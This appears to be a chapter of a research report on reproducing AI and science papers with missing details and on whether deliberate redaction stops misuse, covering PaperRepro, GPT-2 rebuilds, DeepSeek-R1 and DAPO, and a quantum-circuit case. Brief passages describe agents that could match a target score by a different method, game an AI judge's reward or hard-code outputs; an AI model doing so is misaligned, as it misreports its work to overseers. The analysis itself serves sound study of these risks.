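*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaperRepro, a system that looks for missing details in three places outside the paper being reproduced. The categories come from Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists reproduce each other's work and distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | Why it is missing from the paper | Where PaperRepro looks for it | Average gap without this source (recommendation, time series) |
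|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The authors assume that readers know the earlier work | Code of the papers it cites | 21.8%, 25.4% |
| Somatic | It is a feel for what works, which is hard to put into words | Errors, logs and scores from running the program | 49.6%, 52.3% |
| Collective | Everyone in the field does it, so nobody mentions it | Habits shared by many similar programs | 36.9%, 38.7% |

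For the leaf paper, relational knowledge might be the team's method of cropping photographs, which it reused from an earlier plant classifier. Somatic knowledge might be being able to tell from the first few minutes of training that the learning rate is too high. Collective knowledge might be the range of learning rates that everyone in the field uses.

Li, Wang and colleagues define the three kinds of missing detail by what an agent needs to recover them. A detail is relational if the agent needs the cited papers and their code in addition to the paper itself. It is somatic if the agent also needs to run the program, and collective if the agent needs experience from many related papers as well. The same detail can therefore belong to different categories for different agents.

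PaperRepro first picks out the most relevant cited papers and sorts their components into those it can reuse, must adapt or must write from scratch. It then runs the assembled program and repairs it over several rounds. The collective habits come from earlier runs on 191 other papers, from which it kept the techniques that recurred and that improved its results on a separate set of 30.

The team tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommender systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the rebuilt program's score and the official program's score, as a share of the higher one. For example, scores of 0.45 and 0.50 give a gap of 10%. A program that didn't run counted as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for AutoReproduce, the best earlier system, and about 80% for a simple agent. All three used the same language model, Claude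 Opus 4.5, so the difference comes from where and how each system looked for details. PaperRepro's gap varied by task, from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for detecting anomalies in time series.

The last column of the table shows the gaps when the team removed one source at a time. With all the sources, the gaps were 10.8% for recommender systems and 9.9% for time series. They grew most when the agent could no longer run the program and react to the results. Removing the step that picks out relevant papers was nearly as harmful, with gaps of 44.3% and 47.7%, so access to more code is of little use to an agent that can't tell which code applies.

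However, the feedback includes the gap between the program's score and the paper's. PaperRepro keeps making repairs until that gap is small enough or it runs out of rounds, so a small gap is partly a result of this process. It could reach the right score with a different method from the paper's. Human experts did rate its code as more faithful than AutoReproduce's (8.5 out of 10 versus 6.2), which suggests that it recovered many of the real details. But the published tests don't show how much worse it would do if the paper had also left out its scores.

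PaperRepro also depends on code that other researchers have released. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of the code in its first drafts was copied or adapted from cited papers' code. The system would have less to work with in a field where few researchers release code, or for a method unlike earlier ones.

### Twelve readings of one paper

Sometimes a paper allows several reasonable readings, and an agent cannot know which one the authors intended. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in astronomy, where much of the research consists of analysing public data. Agents worked through 13 papers from *Nature*, and a human expert reviewed the problems the agents found. In 11 of the 13, a reproducer would have to make at least one choice that the paper did not settle.

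They studied the consequences in a fourteenth paper, which measured how widely the old stars near the centre of the Milky Way are spread and reported about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is roughly 3,300 light years). The agents repeatedly confirmed that the stars are concentrated towards the centre, but they couldn't reproduce the 2.7 figure. The selection rules in the text gave them nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

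Wang and colleagues identified three open choices: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the region near the galaxy's plane (two), and whether to correct a small known error in the telescope's distance measurements (two). All 12 combinations ran without problems and gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Twelve values spread over 1.37 kiloparsecs are about 0.12 apart on average, so one of them would probably fall near almost any published number in that range. Wang and colleagues fixed all 12 analyses in advance and did not search for the published value. But a system that repairs its program until the score matches, as PaperRepro does, could settle on one of the 12 with no sign that it had picked the version used in the paper.

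The paper included the correction for the telescope's error. The agents had read the value, but they didn't realize it should affect the final calculation until they saw from the 12 results how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once, but for an agent, a detail can be effectively missing even when it is in the paper.

Agents can struggle in astronomy even when a paper's authors help to remove such ambiguities. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 papers chosen for their reproducibility, and the papers' own authors wrote most of the tasks. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 22%. Its best attempts scored considerably higher, which suggests that it could complete more of the tasks than it did reliably.

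### Training agents to fill the gaps

Most of these studies tested general-purpose models, not ones trained specifically to reproduce papers. Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained one for this purpose in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). They created 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. In each task they blacked out one results figure, and the agent had to recreate it by running the experiment. The agent had an hour, a seventh of a powerful graphics card and internet access. Few experiments fit into an hour at full size, so the agent often had to decide how to shrink one without changing what it tests.

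Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small language model that leaves the programming to a much larger one, GPT-5.5. The team trained Faraday by reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks. Another AI system provided the reward by judging whether each attempt tested what the paper describes, supported the paper's claim, resembled the original figure, made good use of the computing time and avoided cheating.

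According to that judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks. It also did better than both on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which it was not trained on. On these tasks, it led by a modest average of 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Since the judge also supplied the training reward, Faraday could have learned to get higher scores without doing better work, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher.

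Faraday relied on GPT-5.5 for its code and still outperformed GPT-5.5 working alone, so better decisions about what to build and test probably explain most of its lead. It was more likely than the other agents to implement the mechanism a paper describes, and less likely to hard-code an output or take shortcuts that made its results look better. Falck and colleagues hid the results but left the description of the method intact, so Replica tests how agents deal with ordinary gaps in papers rather than deliberate redaction.

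General-purpose models are also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Someone who can't find a missing setting has to do the same kind of work (choose an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next), although TasteVal doesn't involve reproducing papers.

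## What happened when developers withheld details on purpose?

Every missing detail covered so far was either an accident or a gap that researchers created for a test. In three well-known cases, though, AI developers deliberately withheld something a reproducer would want. OpenAI did so because it feared misuse of its language model GPT-2. Google cited privacy, safety and business reasons for not releasing a breast-cancer model. The companies behind the first reasoning models were probably protecting a commercial lead.

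### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

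Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this type of network, had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 by June 2019, less than four months after OpenAI announced it. He described the attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* under the name ConnorJL, and estimates that it took him 200 hours and €600 to €800. But Google lent him the computers for the main training run for free, and he believed they were more powerful than OpenAI's.

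Leahy announced the model as a replication, but it turned out to be far worse than the original. His *Addendum* compares the two by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model has a perplexity of 20, its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely continuations.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
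| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy blamed his training setup and hyperparameters. He hadn't known OpenAI's learning rate schedule or how it had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. He had also guessed how to join the texts, and had used a different optimizer because the original needed too much memory. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he didn't go on to fix them or release the model, so nobody knows which difference mattered. He had missed the problem in his own tests because he had let training text get into the test data, and he established how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help.

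Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, did much better. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They published the model, including its weights, between August and November 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. They say the training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated.

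The students named data cleaning as the main gap. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its web pages, so the students could not tell whether their own filters matched. They also tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation, without success. A data sample that OpenAI published later showed that the two teams had chosen different limits on document length, though the mismatch evidently did little harm.

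They did not have Leahy's trouble with hyperparameters, because they started from the code of Grover, a similar language model from another group, and kept its settings almost unchanged. In the terms PaperRepro borrows from Collins, this is relational knowledge, because the detail was missing from OpenAI's paper but available in a related project. Withholding its own training code gave OpenAI no control over what other groups released.

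OpenAI did gain some time. In August 2019, it noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. This was partly because others also held back, including Leahy, who had a model and chose not to share it. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that motivated people could rebuild such models anyway. We can't tell from this whether the delay prevented any harm.

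Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program that trains the smallest GPT-2, about a twelfth the size of the full model, for $20.

Yet parts of OpenAI's original GPT-2 training recipe are still unknown. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) tried to explain why his small models predicted text better than OpenAI's small model but followed instructions worse after the same extra training. He suspected that OpenAI had trained on more text, so he trained two models on 6.4 billion tokens each, twice his usual amount. Each took over three days. He trained one on text without repetition and the other on half as much text, repeated to reach the same total.

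| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Instruction score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small GPT-2 | 3.500 | 25.66 |
| Thomas, all new text | 3.325 | 18.75 |
| Thomas, same text twice | 3.326 | 18.45 |

Thomas's new models predict text better than GPT-2 but still follow instructions much less well. Doubling their training text barely improved how they followed instructions. More text could still explain the gap, because OpenAI may have used far more. Thomas roughly estimates that GPT-2 was trained on 10 billion tokens with 42 passes through them, which would be about 65 times as much text as his new models saw. The prediction test may also favour his models, since its text probably came from the same collection as their training data.

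### Google's breast-cancer model

In January 2020, a Google team reported in Nature that its system could outperform human experts at predicting breast cancer from X-ray images. The paper, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020), did not include the training code or the trained model. McKinney and colleagues said that the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release, but that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

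*Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, October 2020) disputed this in the same journal. It listed the training details the original paper gave for each of the system's three networks.

| Network | Learning rate | Its schedule | Optimizer | Momentum | Batch size | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Not given | Not given | Gradient descent with momentum | Not given | 4 | Not given |
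| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 epochs |
| Case | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | 2 | Not given |

Eight of the 16 applicable entries are missing and a ninth is unclear. The paper also left out the settings for augmentation, the random changes made to images during training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that nobody could independently reproduce the training without this information. They suggested that Google could at least have released the code with small artificial examples, or published the model's predictions alongside the correct labels. If Google couldn't share the patient data openly, it could have let independent investigators check the analysis under controlled access.

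In a reply printed with the comment, McKinney and colleagues accepted the point about hyperparameters. They supplied the missing values and more detail on augmentation in an addendum to the original paper. They defended the rest of their decisions:

- **Data.** Any researcher could apply for access to the larger, British dataset, and another group had already published results on it. The American dataset belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share it.
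- **Code.** Most of the system used open-source components that Google had already released. The remaining code mainly moved data around and ran jobs on Google's own computers, and would be of little use to anyone else.
- **Trained model.** Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. The weights might also reveal something about the patients whose images Google had used, and medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

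The worries about privacy and medical misuse are reasons to be careful with the weights, but not to withhold a learning rate, and Google didn't use them to justify withholding one. The Google team said it had tried to keep the paper readable for doctors, so it probably left out the hyperparameters by accident, though it deliberately withheld the code, the model and part of the data.

Neither side reported an attempt to rebuild the system, so there is no time, cost or score to compare with GPT-2's. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued from the missing details that reproduction was impossible. Someone with suitable images could at least have searched for the missing hyperparameters. The American images were harder to replace, and the addendum could not supply them.

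### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. A month later, a team of academics began publishing its attempts to work out that method. The team did not aim to match o1's performance, which it considered extremely challenging with so little information and such limited resources (*O1 Replication Journey*, 2024).

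*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024) reports surpassing o1-preview, an early version of o1, through what it calls a shortcut. The shortcut was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can copy a skill without revealing how the first developer produced it. Withholding a training recipe therefore protects less if the public can use the finished model and collect its outputs.

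The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more. On 22 January 2025, about four months after o1 appeared, it posted the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes a model that performed comparably to o1. DeepSeek released the model's weights and named its training algorithm, GRPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company did not release the training data or the detailed settings for either stage of training.

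Within about 100 days, many teams had tried to fill these gaps. Some reproduced DeepSeek's smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 unpublished examples, mostly worked solutions to reasoning problems. These teams used R1 to generate their own examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition discussed earlier, and two of the reproductions scored 72.7% and 73.0%. Differences this small mean little on a 30-problem test. A third team used only 1,000 examples and reached 56.7%. Zhang and colleagues took these scores from the teams' own reports, and few of the teams described checking their training data for test problems.

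Rebuilding the reinforcement learning was harder. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce an experiment in which DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a public language model, to score 47 on AIME 2024. Their first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30.

GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. Each answer earns a reward r, which in this version is 1 if the final result is right and −1 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

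Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful. Yu and colleagues fixed this with dynamic sampling, which replaces problems that the model always or never solves. They added it last, after four other changes.

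| Version | What the change does | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| + Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit, instead of punishing reasoning that may be sound | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely words become likely a little faster | 38 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + Token-level loss | Stops words in long answers from counting less than words in short ones | 42 |
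| + Dynamic sampling | Replaces problems with all-right or all-wrong answers | 50 |

Clip-Higher loosens the clipping rule that GRPO inherited from PPO. The usual upper limit of 0.2 restricts rare words most, which makes it hard for the model to explore, so Yu and colleagues raised it to 0.28 and left the lower limit unchanged.

The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues published it with the code and data on 17 March 2025, 54 days after the R1 paper, but did not report the cost. They suspected that DeepSeek had left critical training details out of its paper, and noted that other teams had encountered similar problems.

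The table doesn't show what those details were. Yu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, so dynamic sampling might have added more or fewer than 8 points had it come first. Each version has a single score, averaged over 32 rounds of the test, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. Yu and colleagues also trained on their own set of 17,000 problems because DeepSeek's was secret, and this may account for some of the initial 17-point gap. DAPO works, but DeepSeek's recipe may be different. DAPO also matches only DeepSeek's smaller experiment, not R1, which started from a much larger model.

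Yu and colleagues did know that DeepSeek had scored 47. Without that score, they might have taken 30 for a reasonable result and stopped.

DeepSeek later disclosed more in a supplement to the Nature version of its paper. The supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a section on training details. The training data remained unpublished, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

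### Failures that nobody publishes

These cases probably make reconstruction look easier than it is. A team that spends months trying to reconstruct a withheld recipe and fails has little to publish, so outsiders may never learn that it tried. Leahy's poor scores are public only because he had already announced a success and then corrected it. The Nature exchange includes no rebuild of the breast-cancer model, which could mean that nobody had tried or that somebody had failed without reporting it.

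Fame adds to the bias because GPT-2 and R1 attracted many teams, and one success among them is enough to make reconstruction look easy. Suppose that 30 teams try independently and each has a 10% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, although we would expect 27 of the 30 to fail. The public record would then show a successful reconstruction, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about any one team's chances. A less famous result might attract only two attempts, and at the same 10% chance each, the probability of at least one success would be 19%.

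Some successful replications also stay hidden. By August 2019, when no full-size model was public, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Groups that share the original developer's worries about misuse, or have a product to protect, may not disclose what they have built. OpenAI did not explain how close the groups it spoke with had come to the original, and nobody has counted the groups that tried and failed.

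## Does evidence about accidental omissions apply to deliberate redaction?

Well-known cases such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-R1 are too few to show how often withholding details works. Researchers have much more evidence about accidental omissions, and it is tempting to apply it to deliberate redaction. The argument would go like this:

1. People often fail to reproduce papers that lack certain details.
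2. The missing details cause many of those failures.
3. Authors can leave out the same details on purpose.
4. People who want to misuse the result will then fail too.

If all four claims hold, redaction will block misuse. The reproduction studies are direct evidence only for the first two. The other two concern authors who want the missing details to stay missing and readers who mean harm, and none of the studies looked at either group.

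### What the studies establish

The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. Surveys like Raff's show only that certain gaps were associated with failed reproductions. The reinforcement learning experiments show that leaving out one unmentioned step can ruin a result, though the same step may matter little in another program.

Redacting a detail may offer little protection, even if leaving it out does cause reproduction attempts to fail. A reproduction study usually records one person's or team's attempt, but a redaction has to stop every capable reader, because any one of them could work out the detail and publish it for everyone else.

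### Leaving details out on purpose

In some ways, redaction can hinder reproduction more than the studies suggest. Many accidental omissions are trivial, but a redactor can remove the detail that matters most for reproduction, or several details at once. A redactor can also remove a detail from the paper, the appendix and the code together, whereas the code often supplies what was accidentally left out of the text. Finally, a redactor can refuse to answer questions, and Raff reproduced only one of the 24 papers whose authors never replied to him.

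However, authors don't always know which detail matters most. Researchers credited PPO's success to its clipping rule until tests showed that choices the paper barely mentioned contributed at least as much. Someone redacting that paper might have hidden the clipping rule and published the rule for starting values, when they should have done the reverse.

The redactor also has to consider what is already public. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), by Ovadya and Whittlestone, describes a "composition problem", in which people can combine two harmless-looking pieces of research into something dangerous. A recent case from quantum computing shows that combining sources can quickly undo a redaction.

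### A secret that lasted two months

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems, but nobody has built one yet. In March 2026, Google announced that such an attack would need about 20 times fewer physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, than earlier estimates suggested. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google consulted the US government and withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same.

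About two months later, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar resources. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's own earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, explains that circuits for different purposes share many parts, so a better part that the team had published for another algorithm also helped with this one. The team knew this and had not expected the secret to last the year.

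Gidney thinks the secret would not have lasted long even without those papers. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and in such a small field it could multiply the number working on it by a hundred. They would also know that a solution exists. Someone who has failed 30 times may give up if the task could be impossible, but has good reason to continue if another team has already done it. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had a similar advantage with DeepSeek's method, because it knew the score to aim for. Gidney also warns that criminals could learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

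This is only one case, and it was unusually favourable to the person filling the gap. Schrottenloher was an expert, the missing ideas were in print, and he didn't need private data or an expensive training run. A redaction that hid a hospital's images would probably last longer. But it does show that authors can withhold every detail of a result and still reveal how to get it.

### Who is trying, and what they need

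The studies may also overstate how well redaction works, because the people reproducing the papers had limited time and money. Gundersen and colleagues stopped after 40 hours per paper, and Raff and Rahtz did their reproductions as side projects. A criminal group or a government could assign a team to the task for a year.

Most reproducers also had to match a published number, or at least a published conclusion, whereas someone with bad intentions only needs a system that works well enough for their purpose. PPO without its undocumented extras fell short of the published method but still reached over 80% of its score. Many failed reproductions may therefore have produced systems good enough for misuse. But some uses need very high reliability, and a system that mostly works would be useless for them.

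On the other hand, most of the reproducers were trained researchers, and many potential misusers are not. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" most. These people have enough skill to apply a result but not enough to discover it themselves. Which people are in the zone depends on what the authors release:

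- Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can often write it from the paper.
- Trained weights mainly help people who can't afford the training run.
- A new scientific idea can help even experts, if they would not have thought of it.

Withholding the code while explaining the method in full therefore does little to stop experts. It may stop less skilled people more often than the success rates of Raff or Gundersen and colleagues suggest.

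AI agents are narrowing this difference in skill. *Paper2Code* (2025) introduces a system that writes programs from papers. The paper acknowledges that some authors withhold their code for security reasons and that the system could rebuild it, and it recommends safeguards such as filters for harmful content. The agents in RECLAIM reproduced at most 15% of papers without code, but those tests left out several leading models.

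A redaction also has to withstand tools developed after the paper is published, so a success rate measured today is at best a guide to how well it will work this year. Authors can release more later, but they can't take back what they have already published. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way process an "access ratchet".

### Which details are hardest to recover

Some missing details are much easier to recover than others. Roughly from easiest to hardest, they are those an outsider can search for, those an outsider can find in earlier work, those an outsider can reinvent, and those available only from whoever holds the data or wrote the paper.

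| Missing detail | How an outsider can recover it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Try a few others | Very little, unless most seeds fail |
| Hyperparameters | Search for values that work | The cost of each run and each check |
| A step taken from earlier work | Read the cited papers and their code | Knowing which earlier work to use |
| A new step | Reinvent it, using errors and scores as clues | Suspecting that something is missing |
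| Private data | Get access or collect a substitute | Permission, money and time |
| A choice that only the authors know, with no visible effect on the score | Ask the authors | They can refuse |

Nobody has tested this order directly, but the earlier evidence supports much of it. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 with settings from a related project. Li and colleagues' agent system, PaperRepro, took most of its first drafts in two fields from the code of cited papers. By contrast, more skill would not have helped with the eight papers that Gundersen and colleagues had to drop.

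A detail's rank also depends on the field. Anyone can replace a secret text dataset by collecting web pages, but few people can collect the thousands of breast X-rays needed to replace a secret medical one. A cited paper helps only if it explains the step properly.

The table excludes evaluation code and the exact test split because, as with the BLEU scores, people need them to check a published number but seldom to build a working system. Redacting a detail can therefore do almost nothing to stop someone from building the system, even if omitting that detail often blocks reproduction.

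### How far searching can get

Suppose a paper leaves out five settings, and each has four plausible values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, which sounds like a lot of work. But the searcher may not need the best one. If a share α of all combinations is good enough, the chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 60 random trials lands in the best 5% of combinations is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. *Random Search for Hyperparameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, solves the formula for the number of trials needed to reach a chosen level of confidence, which here is 59. Adding another unknown setting requires no extra trials, as the chapter notes, because the number of settings doesn't appear in the formula.

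That is true for the best 5%, but those may not be good enough. If a single wrong setting ruins training, the number of combinations that work depends on how far off each setting can be before training fails.

| Values that work, out of four, for each setting | Combinations that work | Chance that 60 random trials find one |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 243 of 1,024 | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 32 of 1,024 | 85% |
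| One | 1 of 1,024 | 6% |

Extra settings do reduce the chance of success in this case. With ten unknown settings and two working values for each, only one combination in 1,024 works, and the chance of finding one falls from 85% to 6%. A redactor who hides many sensitive settings can therefore make a random search of this size unlikely to succeed.

A more careful searcher could still get around this if getting some of the settings right raises the score. They could try all four values of one setting, keep the best, and move on to the next. That takes four runs for the first setting and three for each of the other four, or 16, even if only one value of each setting is right. This method fails if the score stays at zero until everything is right, or if the best value of one setting depends on another, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

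The total cost of a random search is

cost = number of trials × (cost of one run + cost of checking the result)

The price of one run can change the answer completely. The table leaves out the cost of checking, and its figures are for runs done one after another.

| One run | 60 runs |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds, for Picard's small image classifier | Half an hour |
| Ten hours, for Rahtz's Pong agent | 25 days |
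| $50,000, for the Brown students' version of GPT-2 | $3 million |

Omitting hyperparameters would do almost nothing to protect the classifier. For GPT-2, most individuals could not afford a blind search for the settings, though a company or government could. Testing settings on a smaller model first can often save money, but the best settings may change with model size.

Checking can instead take the most work, but the quantum circuits were easy to check because a computer can run them on test inputs and count the resources they use. Gidney reports that Google's announcement led directly to a public contest to find better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open contest on the same problem that ranked entries by a computed score. That contest produced a circuit with fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than Google's, although the two groups did not count in exactly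 the same way. With an automatic score, large numbers of people or AI agents can keep trying and know at once when they have improved.

Searching for a missing setting is much harder when each check needs a laboratory experiment or a panel of human judges. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that malicious users may abandon a new capability if they can't tell whether it helps them. The same problem can stop someone searching for a withheld setting, since they may find the right value without realizing it. Withholding settings therefore protects best when runs need a lot of resources and success is hard to measure, and worst when a program can score thousands of guesses overnight.

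### What honest readers lose

A missing detail that prevents misuse also prevents other researchers from checking the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in papers on civil war that were impossible to detect from the text alone. If those papers had redacted their code and data for security reasons, the errors would probably still be hidden.

A false claim about a danger can also do harm. Babbush and Neven point out that unsupported estimates of quantum attacks could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, which is partly why Google published a proof along with its estimate. The proof let outsiders check the claim without revealing the method. Another researcher, Keegan Ryan, found bugs in the public proof code that let invalid circuits pass as valid, and the team fixed them. Such a proof works only for claims that a computer can verify, so it would not suit a claim that a training method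 is safe.

Whether defenders need the missing details depends on the danger. People who protect cryptocurrencies mainly need to know how soon an attack might become practical, because they can switch to quantum-resistant cryptography without seeing the attack circuits. People who build detectors for machine-written text may need the text generator itself. The team behind Grover, the language model whose settings the Brown students borrowed, released its code partly for this reason.

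Redaction can delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for withheld trained weights, but the reasoning also applies to missing details. The model assumes that each group obtains a substitute for the weights at its own constant rate. In the baseline case, this takes well-resourced attackers about 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders about 1.43.

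| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Would gain access from an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Scattered defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other route | 0% | 100% |

These rates are assumed rather than measured. They show how withholding can leave defenders worse off than the attackers it is meant to stop, while still keeping out opportunists. Commey doesn't conclude that open release is better, because that depends on how much harm each group would do.

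### Sharing details with vetted readers

The usual reply is that authors can give the missing details to people they trust. Microsoft did this for research on AI and biology. According to its *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers request the restricted data and methods through a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee then decides whether to grant access. The material is tiered by how hazardous it is.

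*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a different reason. It recommends that a team that believes it has built a conscious system generally not publish the full technical details, because others could copy the system and mistreat it. Only vetted experts and authorities would see those details.

Vetting allows independent checks but doesn't ensure that anyone does them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. This was a small pilot with one person coding the papers, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon even when they don't require a committee's approval.

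Giving defenders early access also works only if they act in time. In Commey's model, they have to put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before any planned public release. If defenders do this at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the release comes after τ years, the chance that defenders are first is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose that defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), attackers need 1.05 years (λ = 0.95), and the full details come out after six months. Defenders then have about a 52% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or get the details. With defenders this slow, withholding the details permanently raises that chance only to 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

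Whoever decides what to withhold may also have motives other than caution. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding details out of caution or to protect its trade secrets. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. It argues from the history of computer security that giving researchers access tends to make products more robust.

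Navaie proposes making each decision about withholding details public. Authors would list the categories of material they withhold, and a named committee with outside members would record who might misuse that material, how likely and serious the harm is, and when to review the decision. Anyone could appeal, and a missing entry would be grounds to refuse the restriction. This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for withholding details, but Navaie has not tested whether such committees make good decisions.

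### How much should researchers withhold?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security, where openness often helps because a company can fix a flaw in its software and send the fix to every user. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits instead. For example, criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the phone relied on people recognizing each other by voice, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so they are not recommending that researchers withhold their work in general.

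Ovadya and Whittlestone don't favour any single policy, but they object to treating the choice as simply open or closed, since authors can vary what they release, when, and to whom. For instance, an author could publish the idea but not the code, or wait until someone else has reproduced the result. Even a redaction that eventually fails may be useful if it gives defenders time they need. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn that restrictions can concentrate power in a few research groups and make the public think a technology is more dangerous than it is.

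The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that conferences and journals give risky papers a review separate from the one for scientific merit. Reviewers could then ask authors to redact parts, release the work in stages or share the code only with vetted people. As a warning, it cites a case in biology in which a US advisory board recommended redacting some research, then reversed its decision after the authors revised their manuscript. It also worries that a formal review could give people a false sense of security. Redaction could do the same if authors assume that leaving out a learning rate makes their paper safe.

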